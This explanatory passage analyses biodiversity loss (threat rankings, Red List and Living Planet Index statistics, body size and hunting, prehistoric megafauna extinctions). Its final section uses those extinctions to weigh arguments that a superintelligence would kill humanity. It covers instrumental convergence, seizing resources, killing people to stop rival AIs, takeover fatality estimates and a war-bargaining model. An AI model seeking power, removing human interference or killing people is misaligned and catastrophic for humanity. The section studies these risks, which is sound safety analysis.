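| Exploitation | 2.46 (2.18–2.82) |
| Pollution | 1.91 (1.67–2.40) |
| Climate change | 1.53 (1.11–2.01) |
| Invasive species | 1.27 (0.98–1.43) |

Land use change and exploitation both did significantly more damage than climate change or invasive species, but the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance. Land use change clearly ranked first on land, while exploitation ranked first at sea, followed by climate change. In Africa and the Americas, exploitation ranked slightly ahead of land use change, though the differences between regions may also be due to chance.

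The ranking depends on what biologists measure. Climate change ranked last of the five as a cause of change in population size, but first as a cause of change in which species live in a place. A warming sea may gain warm-water fish as it loses cold-water ones, which changes the mix of species without necessarily leaving fewer fish. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons contradicted the overall ranking. The studies also covered vertebrates much more than plants or invertebrates. Half of their records began in 1983 or later, so the ranking describes only the past few decades.

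### How logging inflates the figures for exploitation

Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues (2016), in *Biodiversity*, used a simpler method, counting how many Red List entries listed each threat. They included 8,688 species classed as threatened or near threatened, all from groups in which every known species had been assessed. Exploitation affected 6,241 species (72%), farming 5,407 (62%) and climate change 1,688 (19%). The shares add up to more than 100% because over 80% of the species faced more than one major threat.

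Exploitation affects 6,241 of these species, or 72%, but that figure includes logging, which affects more than 4,000. Hunting, fishing and the collection of live animals for the pet trade affect only a little over 2,700, or 31% of all the species. The other 3,500 or so, more than half the total for exploitation, seem to be counted as exploited only because of logging.

Logging threatens the Nicobar shrew, which lives in India, through habitat loss, so the shrew's death is a side effect. Only the trees are harvested, which matters when they belong to a rare species such as a rosewood. Excluding logging, farming threatens twice as many species as hunting, fishing and collecting combined.

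The Wildlife Society classified logging differently in its summary of the October 2025 Red List update. It counted logging as a form of habitat loss, which it called the main cause of the decline in birds. Two accounts of the Red List can therefore give different leading threats even when they agree about what is happening in the forests.

Jaureguiberry and colleagues also included logging in exploitation. Counting it as land use change would presumably widen that driver's lead on land. Bycatch creates a similar problem at sea, because a vaquita that drowns in a shrimp net counts as a victim of fishing. The IUCN's detailed list of threats distinguishes species that people target from those they harm unintentionally, but broad rankings usually combine the two.

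The way threats are classified can also hide the effects of hunting. If a tiger goes hungry because hunters have killed its prey, the database used in a recent study of vertebrate populations lists the threat as habitat loss.

### Common threats and fast ones

That study, *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* (Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,129 populations from 1,281 vertebrate species. Biologists had monitored each population for at least ten years. The researchers noted which threats each population faced and estimated how fast populations changed under each threat.

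| Threat | Share of populations | Average change per year when it was the only threat |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 30.6% | −0.9% |
| Habitat loss | 27.2% | −0.4% |
| Pollution | 7.2% | −1.8% |
| Climate change | 6.1% | −3.1% |
| Invasive species | 5.7% | −6.0% |
| Disease | 3.0% | −4.6% |
| None | 20.0% | +1.7% |

The shares add up to almost exactly 100%, although a population could face up to three threats. They may therefore be shares of all the threats recorded rather than of the populations affected.

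Populations facing the two most common threats declined the most slowly. A population that shrinks by 6% a year halves in about 11 years, while one that shrinks by 0.4% a year takes more than 160. If these averages are right, invasive species do severe damage in a few places, while habitat loss is milder but more widespread.

The averages are very uncertain, however. The 95% range for invasive species runs from a fall of 31% a year to a rise of 10%. The database doesn't record how severe a threat was, so a lightly fished stock counts the same as a heavily fished one. Many of the longest records are of fish and seabirds, and fishing effort varies over the years. A stock that fishermen deplete and then leave to recover can show no overall trend, which may partly explain why exploitation looks so mild.

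Capdevila and colleagues also used their model to predict what would happen if each threat disappeared. Removing exploitation helped most, because it is common and often occurs alongside other threats, but no single removal stopped the average decline. That required removing at least three threats together: exploitation, habitat loss, and either climate change or invasive species.

This result supports an objection to ranking threats at all. Bellard, Marino and Courchamp (2022), in *Ranking threats to biodiversity and why it doesn’t matter*, argue that global rankings mislead policymakers, who may concentrate on the top threat and neglect the rest. The order changes with the place, the kind of animal, the period and the measure, and most threatened species face several threats at once. Bellard and colleagues would rather rank conservation measures by how much good they would do.

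That is sound advice for anyone deciding how to spend conservation money. Clearing rats from a small island may save several species cheaply, even though invasive species came last in the table of head-to-head comparisons. In broad comparisons, though, land use change and exploitation usually take the first two places, in one order or the other. The order of the lower places is much less stable. IPBES ranked climate change third and pollution fourth in 2019, while Jaureguiberry and colleagues, using the review behind that ranking, reversed them.

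### Extinct and threatened island species

Comparing lists of past and present causes is risky if different people compiled them by different methods. Leclerc, Courchamp and Bellard (2018), in *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide*, avoided this by applying one method to 249 extinct and 4,127 threatened species from the same 15 island regions. The Red List gives at least one cause of decline for each of these species.

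Leclerc and colleagues counted links between species and their threats. Invasive species accounted for 50.2% of the 382 links for extinct species, or about 192. A species can have only one link to each threat, so invaders affected about 192 of the 249 extinct species, or 77%. The table converts the other figures in the same way.

| Threat | Extinct species affected | Threatened species affected |
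|---|---|---|
| Invasive species | 77% | 41% |
| Exploitation | 37% | 57% |
| Growing crops | 19% | 57% |
| Pollution | 1% | 9% |

Exploitation's share of links fell slightly, from 24.1% for extinct species to 22.4% for threatened ones. After the conversion, however, the share of species it affected rose by half, because threatened species have 2.6 threats on average and extinct ones only 1.5. The exploitation category probably includes logging here too, since plants make up 40% of the threatened species.

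Some of the contrast may come from poor records. An assessor writing about a bird that nobody has seen since 1890 may name only the most likely cause, while a biologist studying a living bird can list every danger it faces. These gaps in the records could explain why crops and pollution seem to have affected so few extinct species. They can't easily explain why invasive species affected so many, except that a newly arrived predator is often the easiest cause to identify.

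Leclerc and colleagues also checked whether minor threats were distorting the results for living species. They repeated the analysis with the 777 threatened species for which the Red List recorded a serious threat to most of the population, and the pattern was similar.

### Why the causes have changed

Many of the species most vulnerable to invaders are already gone. The brown tree snake, for example, wiped out the Guam flycatcher. The native birds that still live on islands full of rats are mostly those that can cope with rats. New invasions still happen, but many islands now have fewer defenceless species than they did when the early invaders arrived.

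The threatened species also live in different places from the extinct ones. Polynesia and Micronesia account for 43% of the extinct island species but only 11% of the threatened ones. Madagascar has the largest share of threatened species, at 29%. On islands in the Indian Ocean and near the coast of Asia, exploitation and farming are now the main threats, and some of these islands still have large forests that people could clear. Worldwide, the danger has also moved from islands to continents, where habitat loss is the usual threat.

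Hunting laws have helped some species. The sei whale gained international protection in the North Pacific in 1975, and its numbers there have probably increased since. More than 1,200 mature Arabian oryx now live free, and Nitnaware reports that the IUCN moved the species from vulnerable to near threatened in December 2026. The oryx's recovery also depended on captive breeding.

But laws explain only part of the change. Poachers still kill Sumatran rhinos, western gorillas and Chinese pangolins for meat or body parts, according to Maxwell and colleagues. Exploitation also affects a larger share of threatened island species than of extinct ones. Laws may have done more to stop hunters from killing the last animals of a species than to stop hunting.

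One species can also face different threats in different centuries. Sealers hunted the Antarctic fur seal nearly to extinction for its skin in the nineteenth century, and it recovered strongly after they stopped. In December 2026 the IUCN classed it as endangered because warmer seas are reducing its food supply (Китова, 2026, *Более 50 000 видов могут исчезнуть с лица Земли*).

Habitat loss usually takes longer than an invasive species to cause an extinction, and this delay alone would make the list of threatened species differ from the list of extinct ones. Suppose that every year invaders start one species on the way to extinction and clearing starts another, and that the first dies out after 20 years and the second after 200. For the first two centuries, the record of extinctions would contain only species that invaders had killed. After that, each cause would eliminate one species a year,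 but the list of threatened species would include 20 threatened by invaders and 200 threatened by clearing.

Real delays between a threat's arrival and the losses it causes vary enormously, but the wolfsnail wiped out whole populations of *Partula* snails within a few years, while the Alagoas foliage-gleaner survived for about three decades after planters had cleared most of its forest. Slow causes are therefore more prominent in a list of threatened species than in a list of extinctions, even if they eventually destroy as many species as fast ones. Some extinctions from past clearing are still to come, as part of the extinction debt.

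### What a 73% fall means

The Living Planet Index measures the average proportional change in the size of monitored vertebrate populations since 1970. The conservation group WWF publishes it every two years with the Zoological Society of London. *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition gives an average fall of 73% between 1970 and 2022. The index can't show how many animals there are, so this figure doesn't mean that 73% of wild animals have died, though people often read it that way.

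For each population, the compilers divide its present size by its size in 1970, which gives a ratio $r$. They then combine the ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the $n$th root, where $n$ is the number of populations:

$$I = (r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n)^{1/n}$$

This kind of average treats growth and decline evenly. If one population doubles and another halves, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the index stays at 1.

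Suppose biologists monitor one population each of geese, deer and vultures. In one case the vulture population collapses, and in the other the goose population does.

| | 1970 | Now, if vultures collapse | Now, if geese collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geese | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Deer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Vultures | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All animals | 11,050 | 11,001 | 1,250 |
| Fall in the number of animals | | 0.4% | 89% |
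| Fall in the index | | 73% | 73% |

In both cases two populations are unchanged and the third has shrunk to a fiftieth of its size, so the index is

$$(1 \times 1 \times 0.02)^{1/3} \approx 0.27$$

which is a fall of 73%. The index is the same whether 49 animals have disappeared or 9,800. Nor does it mean that a typical population has shrunk by 73%, since two of the three haven't shrunk at all.

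The real index first averages the populations within each species, then combines the species, giving more weight to groups and regions that are rich in species. But a few collapses can still dominate the result. In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (2020), Brian Leung and colleagues showed that an average fall of more than half depended on fewer than 3% of the populations. Without those, the trend was upward. The collapses were real and there is no good reason to ignore them, but the average reflects a mixture of severe collapses and fairly stable populations more than a general decline.

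Whalers had killed most of the Antarctic's blue whales before 1970, so an index that starts then omits the worst of that loss and counts any later recovery as growth. The 2024 edition also gave a fall of 73%, for the period up to 2020. The compilers add new populations to each edition, so the matching figures don't show that the decline stopped for two years.

### Fifty thousand threatened species

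The Red List measures the risk that a species will die out, rather than how far its numbers have fallen. According to Китова, it covered 180,090 species after the update of 3 December 2026, of which 50,633 were threatened. That is about fifty threatened species for every one listed as extinct.

A species can decline a lot without being classed as threatened. Assessors measure the decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and it must normally be at least 30% for a species to be classed as vulnerable on this basis. A steady decline of 73% over 52 years is about 2.5% a year, or 22% in ten years. A mouse species declining at that rate would not count as threatened on this basis, because three generations of mice take much less than ten years and so the ten-year period applies. Three generations of elephants take about 75 years, so an elephant species declining at the same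 rate would normally be classed as at least endangered.

A species can also be classed as threatened without having declined much, because the criteria count a tiny range as a danger. Leclerc and colleagues mention research suggesting that the criteria overstate the danger to many island species, which may be common within their small ranges.

The number of species known to be threatened keeps growing partly because assessors are assessing more species. They have added about 7,500 to the list since IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) appeared, so the rising total is poor evidence of how fast wildlife is declining.

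Китова calls all 50,633 threatened species animals, but also reports that 31,000 threatened species are plants and fungi, which would be about three-fifths of the total. BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) describes more than 1,300 tree assessments in the December update, over 700 of them for Brazilian species. The 50,000 in that title counts all assessed tree species, whether threatened or not, and is only coincidentally close to the number of threatened species. The Living Planet Index includes only vertebrates, so it doesn't measure declines in these trees.

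## How body size affects which human pressure kills a species

People hunt, fish or trap nearly all the large animals that are now threatened. The smallest threatened animals are mostly in danger because people pollute or clear their habitat. An animal's size is therefore a fair guide to whether people endanger it by harvesting it or as a side effect of other activities. Hunting also seems to have wiped out most of the world's largest land mammals, long before anyone kept records.

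### Danger for the largest and the smallest

Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017), in *Extinction risk is most acute for the world's largest and smallest vertebrates*, compared weight with extinction risk in 27,647 species, about 62% of the vertebrates then on the Red List. Risk was lowest at about 35 grams, slightly more than a house sparrow weighs. The odds that a species was threatened rose by 27% with each tenfold increase above that weight and by 177% with each tenfold decrease below it.

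The odds are the number of threatened species divided by the number that aren't threatened. About 17% of all the species were threatened. From that share, a 27% rise in the odds would bring the share to 21%, and a 177% rise would bring it to 36%. Risk therefore rises much faster towards the small end. But the range of sizes is wider towards the large end. A 35-tonne whale is six tenfold steps above the sparrow, and six steps multiply the odds by about four.

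The pattern differs between classes. Among mammals, birds, and sharks and rays, risk rises with weight. Only amphibians, reptiles and bony fish showed higher risk for both their smallest and largest species. Gregor Kalinkat and colleagues drew attention to small freshwater species. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017), in *Reply to Kalinkat et al*, agreed about those but showed that the smallest land animals, mostly frogs, salamanders and geckos, are at even higher risk. Of 128 land species weighing a gram or less, 76 (59%) were threatened, compared with 16% of all land vertebrates. The smallest sea fish were at fairly low risk, perhaps because they tend to have larger ranges. Other biologists disputed the whole pattern, and Ripple and colleagues defended it in *Reply to Pincheira-Donoso and Hodgson* (2018).

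The 2017 study also compared the threats to the heaviest and lightest fifths of each class. Killing by people was the most common threat to the heaviest species in every class except amphibians. The lightest species faced mainly pollution, crop farming, logging, building, and changes to natural systems, such as the damming of rivers. Across all classes, 90% of threatened vertebrates heavier than a kilogram were at risk from killing by people. That figure includes bycatch but not logging.

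Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Are we eating the world's megafauna to extinction?*, studied only the largest animals, defined as mammals and fish of at least 100 kilograms and birds, reptiles and amphibians of at least 40. They counted 362 living species. Of those with enough information, 70% were declining and 59% were threatened. Among the threatened species whose threats were on record, 159 of 162 (98%) were at risk from people killing them for meat or body parts.

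Most of these animals face other dangers too, and a listed threat isn't always the main one. Oregon State University, where Ripple works, mentions snares, fishing nets and damaged habitat. It also reports that 2% of the giants have died out in the past 500 years, against 0.8% of all vertebrates. The comparison is shaky because the 2% is only about seven species.

### Why hunting is worse for large animals

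A large animal yields more meat per kill, which usually makes up for its being harder to find. *Dynamics of starvation and recovery predict extinction risk* describes a rule called Damuth's law, under which the number of animals per square kilometre, $N$, falls with body mass, $M$:

$$N \propto M^{-0.78}$$

An animal that weighs 100 kilograms carries 1,000 times as much meat as one that weighs 100 grams, but species of the larger size are, on average, only about 220 times as scarce. A hunter searching the same ground would find over four times as much meat in the larger species, and could take it with far fewer shots. Species vary a good deal around this average.

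Low density also means there are fewer animals to lose. By the same rule, a forest with 22,000 of the small animals would hold only about 100 of the large ones, and a few hunters could kill all of them in a season.

Large animals also tend to breed slowly. Suppose that a population can multiply by $\lambda$ in a good year, after which hunters kill a share $p$ of it. Its size stays the same if

$$\lambda(1 - p) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

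If a population of 1,000 porpoises grows by 4%, it reaches 1,040, and hunters can kill 40 of them, or 3.8%, without causing a decline. For foxes in Australia, *On rate of increase (r)* gives this share as 65%, which implies that 1,000 foxes can become about 2,860 in a year and that hunters can kill about 1,860 of them. The same percentages apply to adults if hunters kill young and old at the same rate.

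| Animal | What 1,000 can become in a year | Share hunters can kill without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Small whales, dolphins and porpoises | 1,030–1,080 | 3–7% |
| Woolly monkey | 1,150–1,220 | 13–18% |
| Red fox | 2,860 | 65% |
| House mouse | 33,000 | 97% |

The first row uses growth rates from *Management and research efforts are failing dolphins, porpoises, and other toothed whales*. The range for woolly monkeys comes from two birth rate estimates that Bowler, Anderson and colleagues (2015) compare in *Correction*, one from captive monkeys and a higher one from a hunted wild population.

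In *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals*, Hone, Duncan and Forsyth found that the share of a population people can remove without causing a decline falls exponentially as the age of first breeding rises. Large animals usually start breeding late, but some small ones do too. A woolly monkey weighs about as much as a fox, but people can remove a smaller share of its population because it first gives birth at about five years old, whereas a vixen can breed at one.

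These percentages are upper limits because they assume the animals breed as fast as they can, which crowded populations don't. Bad years lower the limits further. *A stochastic model for estimating sustainable limits to wildlife mortality* estimated that a population of 2,953 dolphins could lose about four a year without declining, or 15 if they bred unusually well.

### Why habitat loss is worse for small ones

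Few people hunt a frog that weighs less than a gram. But a hillside too small to feed a herd of deer can support thousands of such frogs, so a small species can survive for a very long time in a range so small that one farmer might clear all of it.

Ripple and colleagues found that species with a range ten times larger had 77% lower odds of being threatened. This is partly because the Red List's criteria include range size, but fossils provide independent evidence. Newsome, Wolf and colleagues report in *Constraints on vertebrate range size predict extinction risk* that a large range is the only thing that consistently protects species in the fossil record.

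Unlike mice, the smallest amphibian species often can't make up for their losses by breeding quickly. The Ecologist's *Small amphibians at greater risk of extinction* reports that research led by Queen's University Belfast found smaller species are at greater risk because their females produce fewer young at a time.

### The large mammals of prehistory

Mammoths, ground sloths and many other large animals died out within about the past 50,000 years, in the first of Johnson's three waves of extinction. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence. Of 57 plant-eating land mammal species weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived: three elephants, four rhinos, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. Australia lost every land species of 50 kilograms or more. On the continents, very few mammals under 10 kilograms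 died out.

Large bones last longer than small ones, which makes the loss of a large species easier to detect. But large animals were also rarer and left fewer bones. The bias toward large species is probably too strong to result from differences in preservation. Earlier extinctions over the past 66 million years show no comparable bias.

The main rival explanation is climate change. The last ice age brought sharp swings in temperature, and the cold grassland where mammoths grazed eventually disappeared. Models suggest that the area with a climate suitable for woolly mammoths shrank severely. In south-eastern Brazil, the decline of large plant-eaters overlapped with a change to wetter weather.

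The best objection to blaming the climate is that large animals had already survived many similar climate shifts. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through several ice ages at least as severe as the last. Most of the extinct species also lived in temperate or tropical places, where the end of an ice age should have harmed them less.

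The dates of large-animal extinctions fit the spread of people better than they fit changes in climate. Most of Australia's losses came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its large animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago, when there was no great change in climate. Africa and southern Asia, where people and their ancestors had lived longest, lost fewer species. Large animals there may have had time to adapt to human hunters, though nobody has shown how.

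Biologists can also date declines in large animals from the spores of fungi that grow on dung, because fewer animals leave less dung. In parts of North America, the spores became scarce about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sharp cold spell that some researchers blame for the extinctions. At a site in northern Australia, they became scarce about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable.

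Archaeologists have found sites where people butchered now-extinct animals in Africa, Eurasia and the Americas, but none so far in Australia or New Guinea. People and large animals also coexisted for a long time in many regions. South American kill sites span about 10,000 years, which rules out the old idea that hunters spread across a continent and wiped out its large animals within a few centuries.

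We would expect a long overlap between hunters and their prey if hunters killed slightly too many slow-breeding animals. If a population of 10,000 mammoths could grow by 4% a year and hunters killed 5% a year, it would shrink by about 1.2% a year and take some 570 years to fall to ten animals. Over a 20-year hunting career, it would decline by only about a fifth. Hunters could therefore have exterminated the mammoths without killing very many in any one year, and without anyone noticing the decline.

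Slow breeding does not fully explain which species died out first. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* models the extinct animals of Sahul, the landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea when seas were lower. Heavier species were generally more vulnerable in the model, but the most vulnerable were not consistently the first to disappear. Hunters may have preferred certain animals or found some easier to reach.

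Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause and see little support for a major role for climate. However, *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) describes the roles of people and climate as still extensively debated, partly because few of the extinctions have been directly dated, and cites evidence that environmental change made some species more vulnerable. The case against people as the main cause looks weak, since any climate explanation has to account for why so many large animals and so few small ones died out this time. Climate may still have influenced when and where particular populations disappeared.

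If hunting was the main cause, most of these species were lost to harvest, as was Steller's sea cow, one of the last giants to die out. Some smaller species then died out as a side effect. Several large scavenging birds in the Americas disappeared, probably because too few big carcasses were left to feed them.

### Protected giants and traded songbirds

Large animals can recover when people stop killing them. Svenning and colleagues report that since the 1960s, Europe's grey wolves have increased about nineteenfold and its bison more than 160-fold. The bison increase looks larger because there were very few to begin with, but red deer and wild boar have also multiplied at least fourfold. The researchers attribute these recoveries to greater public tolerance. Hunters still shoot many deer and boar, though, and boar breed unusually fast for their size.

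Most great whales have been recovering since the moratorium on commercial whaling. *Glimmers of hope in large carnivore recoveries* reports that 27% of the large predatory marine mammals it assessed were threatened, compared with 61% of the large sharks and rays. Many animals in both groups are similar in size and breed slowly. Protection may help to explain the difference, since far more countries allow people to catch sharks than dolphins or seals.

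Some small animals are valuable enough to hunt. Songbird traders in Asia have endangered the Bali myna and the straw-headed bulbul, which buyers want for their song rather than their meat. Neither bird weighs much more than 100 grams. Morton, Lurgi and Edwards (2026), in *Overexploitation risks disproportionate vertebrate downsizing and declines in potential dispersal distances*, cite an estimate that the bulbul has declined by more than 80% in 15 years.

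Morton and colleagues also simulated removing overexploited birds and mammals from 160 local communities of fruit-eating animals. This lowered the average weight of the remaining animals six times as much as removing the same number of species at random. In the median community, the exploited species were 13.7 times as heavy as the others. Leaving out the fifth of communities with the most extreme ratios, some of which included elephants, reduced that figure to 1.9. Hunters and traders still favour large animals in the other communities, but much less strongly.

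Small animals can also be worth hunting for food if they gather in large numbers, as the passenger pigeon, which weighed about 300 grams, did.

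## Whether a superintelligence would kill people out of indifference or hostility

People have rarely wiped out a species because they wanted it gone. They have fairly often hunted useful animals to extinction, and have most often caused extinctions as a side effect of pursuing something else. The table compares eleven cases, including three in which the animals survived.

| Animal | What people wanted | Main motive | Did they know of the danger? | Did rarity stop them? |
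|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger pigeon | Cheap meat | Harvest | Some did | Too late |
| Great auk | Food, feathers, then specimens | Harvest | Yes, by the end | No, collectors paid more |
| Steller's sea cow | Meat | Harvest | Hardly anyone did | No |
| Antarctic blue whale (survives) | Oil and meat | Harvest | Yes | Yes, at a few hundred |
| Baiji | Fish | Side effect | Yes | No |
| Vaquita (survives) | Shrimp and totoaba | Side effect | Yes | No |
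| South Asian vultures (survive) | Healthy cattle | Side effect | Not until 2004 | No, but bans helped |
| *Partula* tree snails | To kill a different snail | Side effect | Specialists did | No |
| Alagoas foliage-gleaner | Land for sugar cane | Side effect | Biologists did, later | No |
| Rocky Mountain locust | Land for crops and cattle | Side effect, probably | No | No |
| Thylacine | Safer sheep | Hostility | Some did | No |

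Among these eleven cases, becoming rare saved only the blue whale, because whalers had to pay to search for the few that were left. Eleven chosen cases can't show how common each motive is, but the motives rank in the same order in the wider record, where side effects account for roughly 60 to 90% of extinctions, harvest for 10 to 39%, and hostility for perhaps 1%.

Hostility may be a rare cause of extinction partly because people are bad at deliberately wiping out species. They have tried to get rid of rats, fire ants and the giant African snail, which breed fast and live in many places, and have mostly failed except on islands. They eliminated the smallpox virus in the 1970s, once they had a good vaccine and a plan for reaching every outbreak. A superintelligence that wanted to eliminate a species would presumably be much more competent, so the small number of hostile extinctions is less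 reassuring than it seems.

### The argument in steps

The argument that a superintelligence would kill people without hating them has five steps.

1. People build an AI far more capable than they are and lose control of it.
2. The AI has goals, and it gives people's survival no weight.
3. Matter, energy and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the AI tries to get as much of them as it can.
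4. Getting them in the way that suits the AI best would kill everyone.
5. The AI has no other reason to spare people, such as their usefulness or the cost of fighting them.

Philosophers call the idea behind step 3 instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses it to argue that people's power to interfere is a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goals are, and says "we do not need to show that the agent dislikes humans". It also mentions an objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that agents with randomly chosen desires would only lean towards such behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats hatred as the wrong thing to ask about, but holds that whether an AI seeks power depends on its objective and constraints.

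The argument can support a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that a superintelligence could exterminate people without hating them. The vultures are almost enough to establish that, since livestock owners killed nearly all of them while trying to cure cows. The strong claim is that it probably would, which requires every step to be likely. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is

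$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

and if each has a 95% chance, it is 77%. So people who differ only modestly about each step can end up far apart on the conclusion.

Animal extinctions provide no evidence about step 1, because the animals did not build the humans who killed them. A review in Lawfare calls the strong claim unproven, largely because of that step. It lists three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The objections below mostly assume step 1 is true and dispute the other steps.

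### Fuel and sunlight

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the strong claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The main reason, given in *Resources for Chapter 5* in the book's online supplement, is that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Whatever the AI wants, it could get more of it by using the same matter and energy differently.

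Soares describes the result in a parable from 2023, which the supplement reprints in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*. A new superintelligence with no grievance against anyone burns every person and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, takes the hydrogen out of the sun to fuse it more efficiently, and uses the energy to reach other stars as fast as it can. Soares has also argued that speed matters a great deal to such an AI, because galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, and a little extra energy at the start might let it reach more of them.

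He once estimated from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre would yield about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight falling on it. That is about right for land. Plants hold roughly 3 kilograms of carbon per square metre of land, and burning them would release about 120 megajoules, while an average day's sunlight delivers about 15. But the AI could do this only once, for a gain of about eight days' sunlight. If it harvested people for fuel, burning the entire human population would yield only roughly the energy that the world now uses in two days.

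The threat to the sun is more serious. If the AI took the sun apart, or surrounded it with collectors, Earth would freeze. People would die as a side effect, even if the AI had no use for their atoms. It would gain very little by collecting the part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though. If $R$ is Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the sun, that part is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{6{,}371 \text{ km}}{149{,}600{,}000 \text{ km}}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{2{,}200{,}000{,}000}$$

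*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) raises a related objection, that an AI could get its resources more easily elsewhere, probably in space. Soares replies that it could do both. An AI that gave people no weight at all would also take the energy in living things if that energy was worth more than the resources needed to collect it, much as crews hunting fin whales also took blue whales. The reply works if the AI is completely indifferent, but even a slight reason to spare people could outweigh so small a gain.

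### Killing people to prevent a rival

Soares also argues that an AI might kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they could build another that might threaten the first. He thinks an AI would probably find it easier to kill people than to protect everything it builds from whatever they might create next.

This would be deliberate killing without hatred. It differs from harvest because the AI would have no use for the bodies, and from accident because the AI would lose something if people escaped. The AI would be better off if people had never existed, provided it had come about in some other way. It is therefore hostile in the same sense as the householder with the wasps' nest, even if it feels nothing. Writers who say that a superintelligence would be indifferent rather than hostile usually mean that it wouldn't hate anyone, which doesn't rule out its wanting everyone dead.

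People seldom have reason to kill animals to protect their plans, because few animals can interfere with them. The wartime cull of British peregrines and the poisoning of vultures by African poachers are exceptions, but neither was an attempt to exterminate a species. Extinctions generally offer little evidence about this motive.

A superintelligence might not need to kill people to stop them from building a rival. They would need chip factories, power stations and engineers, and the AI could take away the factories, much as wardens dehorn rhinos to give poachers less reason to kill them. Killing people might still be quicker or more certain to work. The danger is probably greatest early on, when the AI is only somewhat stronger than people and can't be sure of keeping control.

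In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much each cause contributes. He guesses that if AIs with goals their developers did not intend seized effectively all power, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | 15% |
| Killing people to take or keep power | 5% |
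| An active wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% |

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The table doesn't separate indifference from hostility, because industrial expansion covers several motives. Among his examples, boiling the oceans would kill people as a side effect, taking the biosphere apart for material would be a harvest, and killing people who mildly get in the way would be hostile.

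John Clark Levin objects that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as industry expands around them. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI that began with no interest in people could acquire a reason to kill them once they resisted, so we could not infer much from its original indifference about how the killing would end.

### Why ants are a poor guide to survival

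Most species have survived people. Ants still number about 20 quadrillion, and birds and mammals have lost only about 1.5% of their species since 1500. People ignore most plankton and keep away from jellyfish. An optimist could argue that people would probably survive a superintelligence too, since a stronger party usually has higher priorities than destroying a weaker one.

The usual reply is that ants survive because people leave them somewhere to live. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a possible human extinction as "undramatic" and "incidental", like the daily slaughter of insects on freeways. The comparison illustrates killing without hostility, but not extinction, since cars have killed vast numbers of insects without, as far as anyone knows, exterminating a species. If a superintelligence used a tenth of the planet, people could live on the rest, but if it used the whole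 planet, they would have nowhere to go, like Fiji's mountain ants without their forest.

Unlike most extinct species, people live almost everywhere. This protects humanity from local damage, such as a new plantation or a snake that reaches one island, but not from losing the sun or the oceans.

The 1.5% figure is therefore a bad estimate of people's own chances. It depends on how much land people have needed so far and how well other animals can live on farms and in towns. An optimist would get a very different answer by starting with the giant plant-eating mammals of the last ice age, most of which people probably hunted to extinction.

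### When fighting costs too much

Most human conflicts don't end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein applies the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model to people and AIs.

Suppose the two sides are contesting resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AIs win everything with probability $p$ and lose $c_A$ in the fighting, while people lose $c_H$. War is then worth $p - c_A$ to the AIs and $1 - p - c_H$ to people. Both sides do better by agreeing to give the AIs any share $s$ for which

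$$p - c_A < s < p + c_H$$

If the AIs have a 70% chance of winning a war and each side would lose a tenth of the total by fighting, any deal that gives the AIs between 60% and 80% is better for both sides than war.

Goldstein nevertheless thinks that war is fairly likely, for three reasons. Humans and AIs may disagree about who would win, because an AI's abilities are hard to measure. The balance of power may shift, so the AIs might accept a bargain this year and break it next year. The two sides may also lack what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect. For example, two countries at war can agree to spare each other's cities, but this limit may not work with an AI, which may not have any.

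He applies this only to AIs about as powerful as humans. He writes that such models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the cost of conflict falls as the difference in power grows. If $p$ is 1 and $c_A$ is zero, the AIs would accept nothing less than everything.

Short of that limit, the model gives more reason for hope than it first seems to. Suppose the AIs have a one-in-a-million chance of losing, and fighting would use up a millionth of the total. They would still do better to leave people anything up to two millionths than to fight. If the total is the sun's energy, the sunlight that reaches Earth is a far smaller share than that. The shift in power is a harder problem, because once people had given up the means to fight, only the AIs' own goals would make them keep their word.

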